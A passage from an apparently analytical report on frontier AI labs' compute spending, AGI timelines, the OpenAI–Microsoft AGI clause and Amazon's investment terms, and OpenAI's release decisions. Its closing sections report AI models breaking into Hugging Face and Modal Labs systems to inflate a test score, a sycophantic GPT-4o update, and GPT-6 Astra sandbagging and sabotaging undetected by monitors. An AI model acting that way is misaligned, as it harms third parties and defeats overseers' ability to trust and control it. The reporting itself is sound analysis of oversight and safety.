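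At the same time, Anthropic's computing costs rose from 48% of its revenue in the second quarter to 58% in the third. The company expects to replace its short-term capacity with cheaper long-term capacity, and a price war would hurt it much more if it came before that change.

### What the 2026 figures support

Total demand has grown, as the optimists expected. Anthropic and OpenAI together took in $18.3 billion in the second quarter and $27 billion in the third. That rise of nearly half came in the months just after Axios and Forrester reported that companies were cutting back. The two labs count sales through partners differently, but revenue rose either way. The companies that did cut back were either few or small.

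The sceptics have been right that customers switch easily between labs. Claude Code stalled in July while Codex grew, and OpenAI stalled in October while Anthropic kept growing. For a lab with fixed computing bills, losing customers to a rival does the same damage as a fall in demand. A lab that promised investors rapid growth can therefore miss its target even if the market grows as fast as it expected.

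Customers also remain reluctant to commit to future spending. Anthropic's backlog of undelivered contracted sales grew 28% in the third quarter, to $13.8 billion, while its revenue grew 47%. The total backlog was less than one quarter's revenue.

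## Announced dates for AGI and the computing power ordered on them

A frontier lab orders computing power a year or more ahead, though few of its customers commit to spending in advance. It must base the size of the order on a guess about what its models will be able to do by then and how much people will pay to use them. Once it signs the contract, it owes a fixed amount even if its guess is wrong.

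### What a year's delay costs

Suppose a lab has $50 billion of revenue. It expects much more capable models soon, so it forecasts that revenue will triple every year, reaching $450 billion in year two. It orders computing power for that year that costs half of the forecast revenue. But the models need another year of work.

| | Now | Year one | Year two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue as forecast | $50bn | $150bn | $450bn |
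| Revenue if growth starts a year late | $50bn | $50bn | $150bn |
| Computing bill | | | $225bn |

In year two the lab is $75 billion short before paying any staff. Its only forecasting error was when revenue would start to triple. With enough cash it could wait for the $450 billion in revenue in year three, but it would have to ask investors for that cash just after sales came in two-thirds below forecast.

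A shorter delay can also be fatal. If a lab expects revenue to multiply by *g* each year and commits a share *s* of it to computing, the bill takes all its revenue once growth is late by

$$d = \frac{\ln(1/s)}{\ln g} \text{ years.}$$

The lab in the example reaches that point after about seven and a half months. It would take a year if the lab had expected revenue to double each year, and less than four months if it had expected tenfold growth. So the labs that expect the fastest growth have the least room for error in their dates, unless they commit a smaller share of their forecast revenue.

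### How much Anthropic dared to buy

In the February 2026 interview, Patel asked Amodei why he had been cautious in ordering computing power. Amodei had a 50/50 hunch that a "country of geniuses in a data center", meaning AI that matches Nobel Prize winners, would arrive within one to two years, or perhaps three. He was at least 95% sure it would arrive within ten. Patel argued that because human wages total about $50 trillion a year, a lab that really expected such a system soon should want the biggest data center it could get.

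Amodei replied that he was confident about the technology but much less sure how soon it would bring in money. Even if an AI could cure diseases, factories would still have to make the drugs and regulators would have to approve them. He thought the lag between the AI and trillions of dollars in revenue could be one or two years, or at a stretch five. Contracts for computing power also run for years, so the $1 trillion order that could bankrupt a company in his example would total $5 trillion. He said Anthropic was buying enough computing power to do well if demand was strong, but not enough to serve another two years of tenfold growth.

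Patel also objected that a lab with a country of geniuses wouldn't need customers right away, because it could put the geniuses to work on better AI. Amodei answered that research has diminishing returns. If a lab spends $100 billion a year on computing and raises research's share from 50% to 70%, its researchers get only 1.4 times as much computing power. Amodei thought the extra $20 billion might be better spent on serving customers or hiring engineers.

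Patel said that all this would suit someone who thought AI was ten years from earning trillions. Amodei disagreed, and said it was hard to see how the industry could fail to reach trillions in revenue before 2030. His position is consistent, but it means that Anthropic orders computing power based on a more cautious sales forecast, rather than the AGI date he gives in public.

That forecast was too low. Tenfold growth from January would have taken Anthropic's annualized revenue to about $42 billion by mid-August, but third-quarter sales ran at $68 billion a year. Anthropic grew faster than even the rate Amodei had been afraid to bet on, so it had to rent extra computing power at short notice.

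Amodei had illustrated this outcome to Patel with round numbers. A lab spends $100 billion on computing and uses half of it to serve customers, who pay $150 billion, so it makes $50 billion. If customers want only half as much, the lab loses $25 billion and has three quarters of its computing left for research. If they want half as much again, it makes $125 billion but has only a quarter left for research. On this view, a profit partly means that the lab ordered too little computing. Anthropic's figures fit this view. Lorica (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO*, reports that the company brought in $2.08 for every dollar it spent on computing in the second quarter, up from about 40 cents in early 2025 and above the $1.50 in Amodei's example.

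### The dates and their record

OpenAI has given the most precise dates. In October 2025 Altman said the company aimed to build an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* (2025).

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026), published on September 6, that it had reached the first goal "according to our measurements". It defines an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for every workday of human labor in OpenAI's research organization. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at list prices, or about $150,000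 over a working year.

Those figures measure how much researchers use the agents, which is easier to count than how much the agents help. OpenAI also found that on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, researchers had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful cases. That still fits the definition of an intern, since interns need supervision. Noam Brown, a senior researcher at the company, told The Information that he would pick GPT-5.6 over a human intern for most tasks.

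Outside tests also make OpenAI's "few days" believable for tasks with checkable answers. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures their "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the best public models at up to 27 hours on such tasks, or more than three working days.

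The March 2028 goal is much harder. Time horizons have been doubling about every 3.6 months, and at that rate they would reach nearly 600 hours, or 15 working weeks, by March 2028. But a researcher also has to decide what is worth working on. High-level planning was still a tiny part of what OpenAI's agents did in August. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). OpenAI has kept the date and reports "strong progress".

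Amodei told Patel that he had expected powerful AI in 2026, maybe 2027, and wouldn't be surprised to be off by a year or two. Patel read out Anthropic's prediction that systems with the intellect of Nobel Prize winners and the ability to use any software a person can would arrive in late 2026 or early 2027. By December 2026, AI had reached that level in parts of mathematics, but METR's results on judgment suggest that it hadn't done so generally.

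Amodei was right about a shorter-term forecast. In December 2025 he told Fortune that Anthropic's revenue would quite likely pass OpenAI's within a year (Fortune, 2026). By the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue was 70% higher than OpenAI's. Anthropic's figure includes the share of sales that its partners keep, which OpenAI leaves out, but Anthropic would still have been ahead without that share, even if it were a quarter of sales.

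Elon Musk has pushed back his forecast for AI smarter than any human. In an April 2024 interview with Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, he said he expected it within about two years. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, he said he expected it by the end of that year, or in 2027 at the latest. A delay may cost Musk's company, SpaceX, less than it would cost a stand-alone lab, because SpaceX has been renting computers to Anthropic and Google.

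| Source of the date | Goal | Due | Position in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Automated research intern | September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's own measurements |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Not yet due |
| Amodei, February 2026 | "Country of geniuses in a data center" | 2027 to early 2029 | Not yet due |
| Musk, April 2024 | AI smarter than the smartest human | By spring 2026 | Missed |
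| Musk, January 2026 | AI smarter than any human | End of 2026, or 2027 | Not yet due |

OpenAI could meet its first goal on time partly because the goal was modest. Musk's target of AI "smarter than any human" has no agreed test, so he could declare success or postpone the date again, and investors couldn't prove him wrong either way.

### Closing the loop

Anthropic has given no date for its most important goal, recursive self-improvement, or "closing the loop". *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published in June 2026, describes how the company's work has changed from people writing code by hand to agents that work alone for hours. It lists recursive self-improvement as the last stage, with the date "20XX?".

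Mowshowitz paraphrases Anthropic's prospectus as saying that recursive self-improvement is the core of the business plan, and that without it the company will lose to its rivals. If AI doubles the speed of a lab's research, the lab makes two years of ordinary progress in one, and a rival that hasn't sped up falls a year behind. Customers who want the best model would then have little reason to stay with the rival. Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026) notes that the prospectus also lists recursive self-improvement among its safety risks, so Anthropic is asking shareholders to fund something it considers a risk.

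In May, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a better than 60% chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

METR looked for signs of recursive self-improvement at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's central estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration, and it saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further. Mowshowitz adds that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

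Investors can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. METR also says much of that evidence can be interpreted in several ways. The assessment came out two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, so buyers had METR's conclusion about the core of the plan but little of the evidence for it.

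Automating AI research would also weaken Amodei's case for caution. Diminishing returns are a good reason not to spend another $20 billion on research when the money buys a slightly bigger model. If the same computers could also do the work of thousands of good researchers, Patel's objection would be much harder to answer, and Anthropic would have a reason to order far more computers.

### Are short timelines fundraising talk?

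Some commentators think the labs talk about powerful AI because it helps them raise money. Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts* calls such writing "marketing gold", and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's warning over AI self-improvement has a hidden message* describes Anthropic's June warning as a case for buying more computing power. The timing of some announcements supports this view. For example, OpenAI announced the dates for its AI intern and AI researcher along with its plan to spend $1.4 trillion on computing power.

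People inside the labs seem to believe their employers' claims. In surveys Anthropic published in October 2026, 91% of the staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. Many of those employees own shares and joined because they expected AI to matter, so their answers are better evidence that they are sincere than that they are right. They may well overrate their tools. In an internal survey in April, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI sped up their coding by about 4 times on average. A METR study found a speedup of 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thought its estimate was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part.

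In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that doesn't sell AI models, forecasts when a leading lab would rather dismiss its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. Progress has run at roughly 70 to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, a scenario the group published in 2025. If it continues at 75%, a lab would reach that point in mid-2027. One of the three forecasters is more cautious and gives a 60% chance by January 2030. All three assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

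*A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) records that two members of the group, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, moved their AGI dates later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026. Forecasters outside the labs would have little reason to predict short timelines if these were only a sales pitch.

Most outside experts expect a much longer wait. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) surveyed a panel in April and May. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records. The institute counts an AI as AGI only if it is on sale, costs no more than five times as much as a person, and outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the important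 tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. OpenAI could build its automated researcher on time without meeting that definition.

The panel has underestimated AI progress on the questions that can already be checked. Its median expert expected models to reach a time horizon of 3.4 hours at an 80% success rate by the end of 2026. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR measured 3.1 hours. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to, by 2040 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). That implies a low probability for the first year, but OpenAI published a solution to one of the problems in September 2026. The panel may be underestimating progress toward AGI too. However, AI can be trained against automatic checks in mathematics and coding, and most occupations have no comparable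 checks.

The labs' revenue forecasts don't depend on AGI arriving on the dates their leaders give. Amodei described a slow case to Patel in which the industry's revenue reaches the low hundreds of billions by 2028 and trillions by 2030. Anthropic projects nearly $200 billion for 2028, and OpenAI projects $350 billion for 2030. An investor could think Amodei's date for the country of geniuses is several years too early and still find those figures plausible. If he is right about the date, both companies' projections are probably too low.

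### Does capability bring revenue?

Revenue has closely followed capability for several years. The AI Futures Project found that the leading lab's annualized revenue grew tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The index was rising by about 15 points a year. At that rate, two months of ordinary progress should add nearly 50% to revenue.

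OpenAI's annualized revenue didn't rise in October or November, just after the company published some of the most impressive results from any lab. On September 8 it published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours, Live Science reported. On October 6 it posted manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematical problems.

That contrast weakens the claim less than it seems to. Retraction Watch reported that an unreleased model had written the October manuscripts, so customers couldn't buy access to it. Hardly anyone pays for theorems either. The prize for a Millennium problem is $1 million, about what OpenAI takes in from ordinary sales every ten minutes. Two months is also a short time to test a pattern that took years to appear.

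The events of the autumn are evidence that having remarkable models doesn't guarantee a lab will be paid for them. Customers switch labs so easily that revenue also depends on a lab's lead over its rivals, as Anthropic found in the third quarter.

METR's November results suggest another reason for a gap. An AI can practise millions of times on a proof or a program because a computer can mark each attempt, but there is no such test for choosing a business strategy. If most of the work that companies pay people for is closer to strategy, mathematical results will improve much faster than sales grow. Anthropic points out that knowledge workers create more than $40 trillion of economic value a year, but Lorica notes that this is very different from what a model provider can charge for.

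Even if a lab knew exactly how capable its models would be, it couldn't safely base its computing order on that alone. The AI Futures Project expects Anthropic's tenfold annual revenue growth to slow, and its members' estimates of the current rate range from fivefold to sevenfold. Over two years, fivefold growth multiplies revenue by 25 and sevenfold growth by 49. If a lab planned for sevenfold growth, committed half the expected revenue to computing and got fivefold growth instead, it would owe 98% of its revenue for computing.

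## AGI as a condition in contracts with Microsoft and Amazon

A lab can change its public AGI date without breaking a contract. But from 2019 to 2026, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, then its largest investor, included a clause under which Microsoft would lose rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. The two companies rewrote the clause several times and dropped it in April 2026. Amazon's investment in OpenAI that year may also have had an AGI condition, but Amazon paid in full without waiting for any such condition to be met.

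### A license that ended at AGI

The AGI clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft would have voided Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. When Microsoft first invested in 2019, OpenAI said it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" to pay for computing power. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the wording from then on.

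OpenAI would have gained from a declaration of AGI, because it could then have sold its best technology itself, licensed it to Microsoft's competitors or withheld it from everyone. Microsoft would have gained from a delay in that declaration. Microsoft probably gave up little by agreeing to the clause in 2019, when OpenAI had no product and most people thought AGI was far off.

Applying the clause required a way to tell when OpenAI had reached AGI. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", but doesn't specify how to measure that work or who should judge.

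### The $100 billion definition

The Information reported in December 2024 that a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft set a more concrete test for AGI. OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate about $100 billion in profits, the maximum total owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft.

This test measures commercial success, so a chatbot able to earn $20 billion a year from advertising for five years would pass, while a system that proved famous theorems at a loss would fail. OpenAI still stood to gain from declaring AGI, but it could take its technology back only once it could earn enough to pay its early investors in full. Microsoft therefore had less to gain from a delay than under the charter's vague definition.

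The reported wording requires only that OpenAI be able to generate the profits. OpenAI could therefore have argued that a new model would earn $100 billion in the future, and supported the claim with the same optimistic forecasts it shows investors. If the test had required OpenAI to earn the profits first, the company could hardly have passed it this decade, since forecasts given to investors had it breaking even only in 2030.

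### The expert panel of October 2025

In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI announced that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Until the panel verified AGI, Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and its cloud service, Azure, would remain the only cloud to offer OpenAI's API, which other companies' software uses to access the models. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.

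OpenAI still gained from an early declaration and Microsoft from a late one, but OpenAI could no longer decide alone whether it had reached AGI. The 2030 limit also reduced the stakes. If OpenAI built its "true automated AI researcher" on schedule in March 2028 and the panel accepted it as AGI, Microsoft would lose access to the research methods less than three years early.

The October agreement also let OpenAI develop products jointly with other companies, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power, according to GeekWire. In exchange, OpenAI committed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. These changes made a deal with Amazon possible.

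### Same clause, higher stakes

OpenAI announced Amazon's investment on February 27, 2026. The same day, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that the definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved were unchanged. They didn't give the definition, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the panel would apply the $100 billion test.

The wording was the same, but OpenAI now had more to gain from declaring AGI. Amazon wanted to offer OpenAI's models to its cloud customers, and verified AGI would have ended Azure's exclusive right to offer the API. An early declaration would also have hurt Microsoft more than before, because its biggest cloud competitor could then have sold the same models.

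Altman told CNBC (2026) that AGI now seemed "like a near term thing" and that OpenAI was not making new deals that end when it arrives.

### Payments "independent of OpenAI's technology progress"

Two months later, OpenAI renegotiated its deal with Microsoft and gained the freedom to sell through Amazon. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* cites a report that Microsoft thought OpenAI's plans with Amazon might violate the Azure contract. Altman and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, reportedly negotiated the new terms personally.

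OpenAI (2026) published the main terms on April 27. It can now sell its products through any cloud company. Microsoft keeps its license to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the license is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", but the total is now capped. Willison and The Decoder conclude that the AGI clause is gone.

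Under these terms, neither company now gains from declaring AGI or delaying it. The new wording implies that AGI could previously have ended the revenue payments. If so, the change removes a large sum from dispute. OpenAI forecasts revenue of $350 billion for 2030. If all of it counted, each percentage point of revenue share would be worth $3.5 billion that year, before applying the cap.

As part of the change, Microsoft stopped giving OpenAI 20% of the revenue from selling OpenAI's models on Azure, according to The Decoder. Axios' *OpenAI to make its models available via Amazon's servers* (2026) describes this as revenue OpenAI gave up for flexibility.

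### What Amazon agreed to pay, and when

Amazon agreed in February to invest $15 billion in OpenAI at the end of March and $35 billion later. According to Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), it must invest the $35 billion if OpenAI meets "specified milestones" or lists its shares in the United States, but it could choose to do so earlier. The contract, Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026), sets the timing.

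| What leads to payment | When Amazon pays |
| --- | --- |
| Amazon chooses to buy some or all of the shares | Sixth business day after it notifies OpenAI |
| OpenAI meets the undisclosed milestones | Five business days after Amazon receives notice |
| OpenAI prepares to list its shares | Four weeks after Amazon receives notice, or five business days after OpenAI publicly files its prospectus, whichever is later |

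OpenAI had to notify Amazon within two business days of meeting the milestones. Amazon's commitment would expire on December 31, 2028, or earlier if the companies' collaboration agreement ended. Amazon redacted the milestones from the public copy, along with certain events that could block the payment.

The published text never mentions AGI. The Information, citing three people involved, reported during negotiations that the $35 billion could depend on OpenAI reaching AGI or going public. The contract does include a public listing as a condition, which makes the report about AGI more credible, but the companies could have changed the AGI condition before signing.

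Altman's CNBC remark doesn't show whether the Amazon deal had an AGI clause, though GeekWire took it as a sign that there was none. He was talking about deals that end when AGI is reached, whereas the reported condition would have triggered a payment. OpenAI also said in February that it expected the $35 billion "in the coming months". If AGI was the only milestone besides a listing, OpenAI expected to reach AGI or go public within months.

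### Who would have gained from an AGI milestone

If the milestone was AGI, OpenAI could have collected $35 billion from Amazon within seven business days of meeting it. Amazon might not have objected, because it had fixed the price at about $688 a share, and a company that had really built AGI would probably be worth more than OpenAI was in February.

Amazon and OpenAI would have had more reason to fight if OpenAI's shares had been worth less than $688. At $400 a share, for example, Amazon would have owed $35 billion for shares worth about $20 billion. OpenAI would then have been most tempted to declare AGI, because it couldn't have raised money on such good terms elsewhere. The redactions keep outsiders from knowing whether anyone independent would have checked such a claim.

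### Amazon paid in full by the end of July

Amazon paid $13.7 billion of the $35 billion in the second quarter and the remaining $21.3 billion after June 30, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*. It disclosed the last payment on July 31 but did not say why it had paid. OpenAI had neither gone public nor reached the technology milestone, according to a Financial Times report cited in 张's *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic*. Amazon reportedly agreed to pay the full amount after OpenAI's new deal with Microsoft cleared the way for Amazon's partnership with OpenAI.

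The contract fits that account. OpenAI had filed confidentially for a listing in June, but the listing plans didn't oblige Amazon to pay until after a public filing. Meeting the milestones would have required Amazon to buy all the remaining shares, but it bought them in at least two parts, which the contract allowed for voluntary purchases. This isn't conclusive, because Amazon redacted the end of the milestone clause and the contract also allows partial purchases if regulators delay the rest. But Amazon most likely paid voluntarily, so OpenAI got the money without having to claim AGI.

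Amazon had commercial reasons not to wait. OpenAI had agreed to expand its purchases from Amazon's cloud business by $100 billion over eight years, and Amazon would have lost its right to the remaining shares if the collaboration had ended. The fixed price also soon looked cheap, because by October OpenAI was asking new investors to pay much more.

### Did anyone declare AGI early or late?

There is no public record of OpenAI declaring AGI while the Microsoft clause was in force. It had the most to gain between February and April 2026, when a verified declaration would have let it offer the API on Amazon's cloud and might also have brought in $35 billion. OpenAI instead negotiated for the freedom to offer the API there, and gave up revenue to get it. This is fairly good evidence that the clause didn't lead OpenAI to declare AGI falsely.

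It's weaker evidence about how a lab would behave with fewer obstacles. OpenAI needed the panel's agreement and still depended on Microsoft for much of its computing power. According to the Financial Times report, Microsoft had considered legal action over the Amazon partnership alone. A doubtful claim of AGI would very likely have ended up in court.

A late declaration would be harder to detect, because a company can delay by saying nothing. Microsoft gained most from delay, but OpenAI decided when to declare AGI. The nearest thing to evidence of delay is the $100 billion test, under which a system could meet the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter and still not count because it earned too little. But nothing public suggests that OpenAI had such a system in 2023 and used the contract to conceal it.

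The clause could also have affected the negotiations without anyone declaring AGI. As AGI began to seem closer, Microsoft had more reason to worry about losing its rights, and OpenAI could ask for more in return for giving up the clause. This may partly explain why Microsoft accepted the loss of exclusivity, but that is a guess, because the published accounts of the talks focus on the dispute over Amazon.

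### Why the companies chose fixed dates

OpenAI said the new terms would bring certainty and "greater predictability". To see what the old clause did to predictability, suppose OpenAI owes Microsoft $10 billion a year for five years, but payments stop if a panel verifies AGI. If the chance of that is *p* at the end of each year, the expected total is

$$10\,\left[1 + (1-p) + (1-p)^2 + (1-p)^3 + (1-p)^4\right] \text{ billion dollars.}$$

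That comes to about $45 billion if *p* is 5% and about $31 billion if it is 25%. Anyone valuing either company would have to guess when AGI will arrive and whether a panel would recognize it. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and its investors can value payments that end in 2030 much more easily.

But uncertainty alone doesn't explain the change. If OpenAI put the chance at 25% and Microsoft put it at 5%, OpenAI would expect to pay $31 billion and Microsoft would expect to receive $45 billion. No fixed sum would look better to both of them than keeping the clause, unless they valued certainty for its own sake or had something else to trade. In April they had other terms to trade. OpenAI wanted a cap on its payments and the right to sell through Amazon, while Microsoft wanted income that a declaration of AGI couldn't stop.

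Amazon's next large deal with a lab, its April commitment to Anthropic, used a condition that is much easier to check. According to Amazon's first-quarter accounts (2026), Anthropic can draw the money not paid upfront, in exchange for notes or shares, as Amazon delivers agreed amounts of computing capacity.

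## OpenAI's release decisions under commercial pressure

OpenAI's revenue targets still give it a reason to release models early, even though its contract with Microsoft no longer rewards an early declaration of AGI. A new model can bring in customers within weeks, while another month of safety testing brings in no revenue. Critics have said since 2024 that OpenAI bases its launch decisions on this commercial incentive.

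It would support the critics' case if executives had set a launch date before testing ended, overruled a tester's warning, or loosened a safety rule in response to a rival. If OpenAI gave up a profitable release because of its tests, that would count against it.

Motives are harder to establish, because outsiders usually see only the decision. A company that launches on a date it chose in advance may have tested properly and found nothing wrong, and one that delays may be short of computing power or complying with a government's request to wait. Safety and profit often favor the same choice. For example, a coding agent that deletes customers' files is both unsafe and hard to sell. The best evidence of motive comes from cases where safety and profit conflicted and someone involved described how the company chose.

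### GPT-4o's week of testing

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. In July, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into a single week. According to employees, the company planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

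The Wall Street Journal later reported that safety staff had worked 20-hour days without time to check their results. Further analysis after the launch found that the model exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion, the ability to change people's minds. OpenAI's safety report, published that August, rated the model's persuasion risk as borderline medium, and the company's rules allowed the release of models rated medium or lower. More careful testing therefore probably wouldn't have stopped the release under those rules, but OpenAI didn't know that when it chose the date.

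OpenAI seems to have hurried more because of Google than for immediate revenue, since it gave GPT-4o to free users as well. Jan Leike, who co-led the team working on controlling future, more powerful systems, resigned that week. He wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

OpenAI kept shortening its testing periods. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers had less than a week with OpenAI's o3 model, compared with six months for GPT-4. OpenAI said that automated tests had made the work faster. That is plausible for tests a computer can mark, but a GPT-4 tester told the newspaper that some of that model's dangerous abilities took two months to find.

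### The update that flattered users

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users. The model praised bad ideas, encouraged impulsive decisions and agreed with users who were angry or upset. OpenAI began rolling back the update three days later and explained the mistake in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The fault came partly from a new training reward based on whether ChatGPT users clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, and the new reward weakened an older one that had limited flattery.

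Before the launch, the update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery, so it had only this vague complaint to weigh against the good results. It released the update, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

The New York Times reported in November 2025 that people who tried this version were more likely to come back to ChatGPT every day, and that the team responsible for the model's behavior had found it too eager to validate users, whereas OpenAI said nobody had explicitly flagged flattery in the hands-on testing. In both accounts, popularity with users outweighed the testers' doubts. OpenAI had good commercial reason to care about daily visits, because it sold subscriptions and was to start selling ads less than a year later.

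OpenAI promised afterwards to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when user tests looked good.

### The rule about rivals' releases

Ten days before that update, OpenAI revised its safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*. Under the framework, OpenAI can't release a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model that reaches the "Critical" level needs such safeguards even during development.

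The April 2025 revision of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework added a clause under which OpenAI may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has actually changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

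The argument for the clause works fairly well for misuse. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of attempts to get help with a cyberattack, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop only half. Most attackers will use the rival's model, so OpenAI's strict safeguards prevent little harm and still annoy honest customers. If OpenAI relaxed them to stop 60%, they would still be stronger than the rival's.

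The argument is much weaker for a model that acts against its users' wishes. If a rival's agent breaks into other companies' computers, a badly behaved OpenAI agent still adds to the damage. OpenAI also judges for itself whether the conditions hold. Its Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders from several departments, makes recommendations that top leadership can approve or reject. A board committee oversees the decisions.

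The clause shows that OpenAI planned for the possibility that competition would affect its safety rules, but not that competition has done so. OpenAI would have to make any use of the clause public. In May, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

### Sworn evidence and the accounts of former staff

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in 2026, was mainly about whether the company had abandoned its nonprofit mission, but some of the evidence related to how its executives treated internal checks. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist, confirmed in an October 2025 deposition that he had written a memo to the board's independent directors accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". The memo relied heavily on material from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. The board dismissed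 Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him within days.

According to a March 2025 Wall Street Journal article adapted from Keach Hagey's book about Altman, he told Murati that OpenAI's lawyers had said GPT-4 Turbo didn't need review by the safety board that OpenAI ran with Microsoft. When Murati asked the top lawyer, he was confused about where Altman had got that idea. The article also reports that Altman told directors the safety board had approved three changes to GPT-4, but one director, Helen Toner, found that it had approved only one.

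If these accounts are right, OpenAI's leaders were willing to bypass a safety check when the company's costs were far lower than they are now, which makes the need for revenue a less complete explanation. Altman may have just been impatient to ship, and a misunderstanding could account for any single incident. Former staff who talk to reporters have also often left because they disagreed with the company, so they are more likely to remember warnings it ignored than those it heeded.

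### A pause before GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI acted differently in July 2026, when its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Modal Labs, a cloud company, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its model training because of the breach.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, cites another reason for caution, early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for hacking. OpenAI had stopped training for two weeks, according to Fortune (2026), and was still holding back its largest planned runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks. The company said it had "incurred great cost". Its new monitoring adds about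 20% to its computing needs, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

The pause is moderate evidence against the critics. Anthropic had insisted days earlier that it didn't need to slow down, which OpenAI could have used as a reason to carry on, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that both companies were preparing to list their shares. But OpenAI's framework already required safeguards during the development of a Critical model, so the company was partly following its own rules. It also kept working on products for customers, so the pause threatened future sales more than current ones.

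OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, sixteen days after announcing new safeguards. Fortune (2026) had reported that OpenAI would limit the release because of the model's hacking ability. OpenAI had also deactivated an unnamed, unreleased model that played a key part in the Hugging Face breach.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that monitors flagged GPT-6 Astra for serious misbehavior about half as often as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But Astra was also harder to monitor. When testers told it to deliberately do badly on an evaluation, it could do so undetected, and it could sometimes carry out sabotage without the monitors noticing. OpenAI released it anyway, with extra monitoring whenever customers let the model use tools.

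### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

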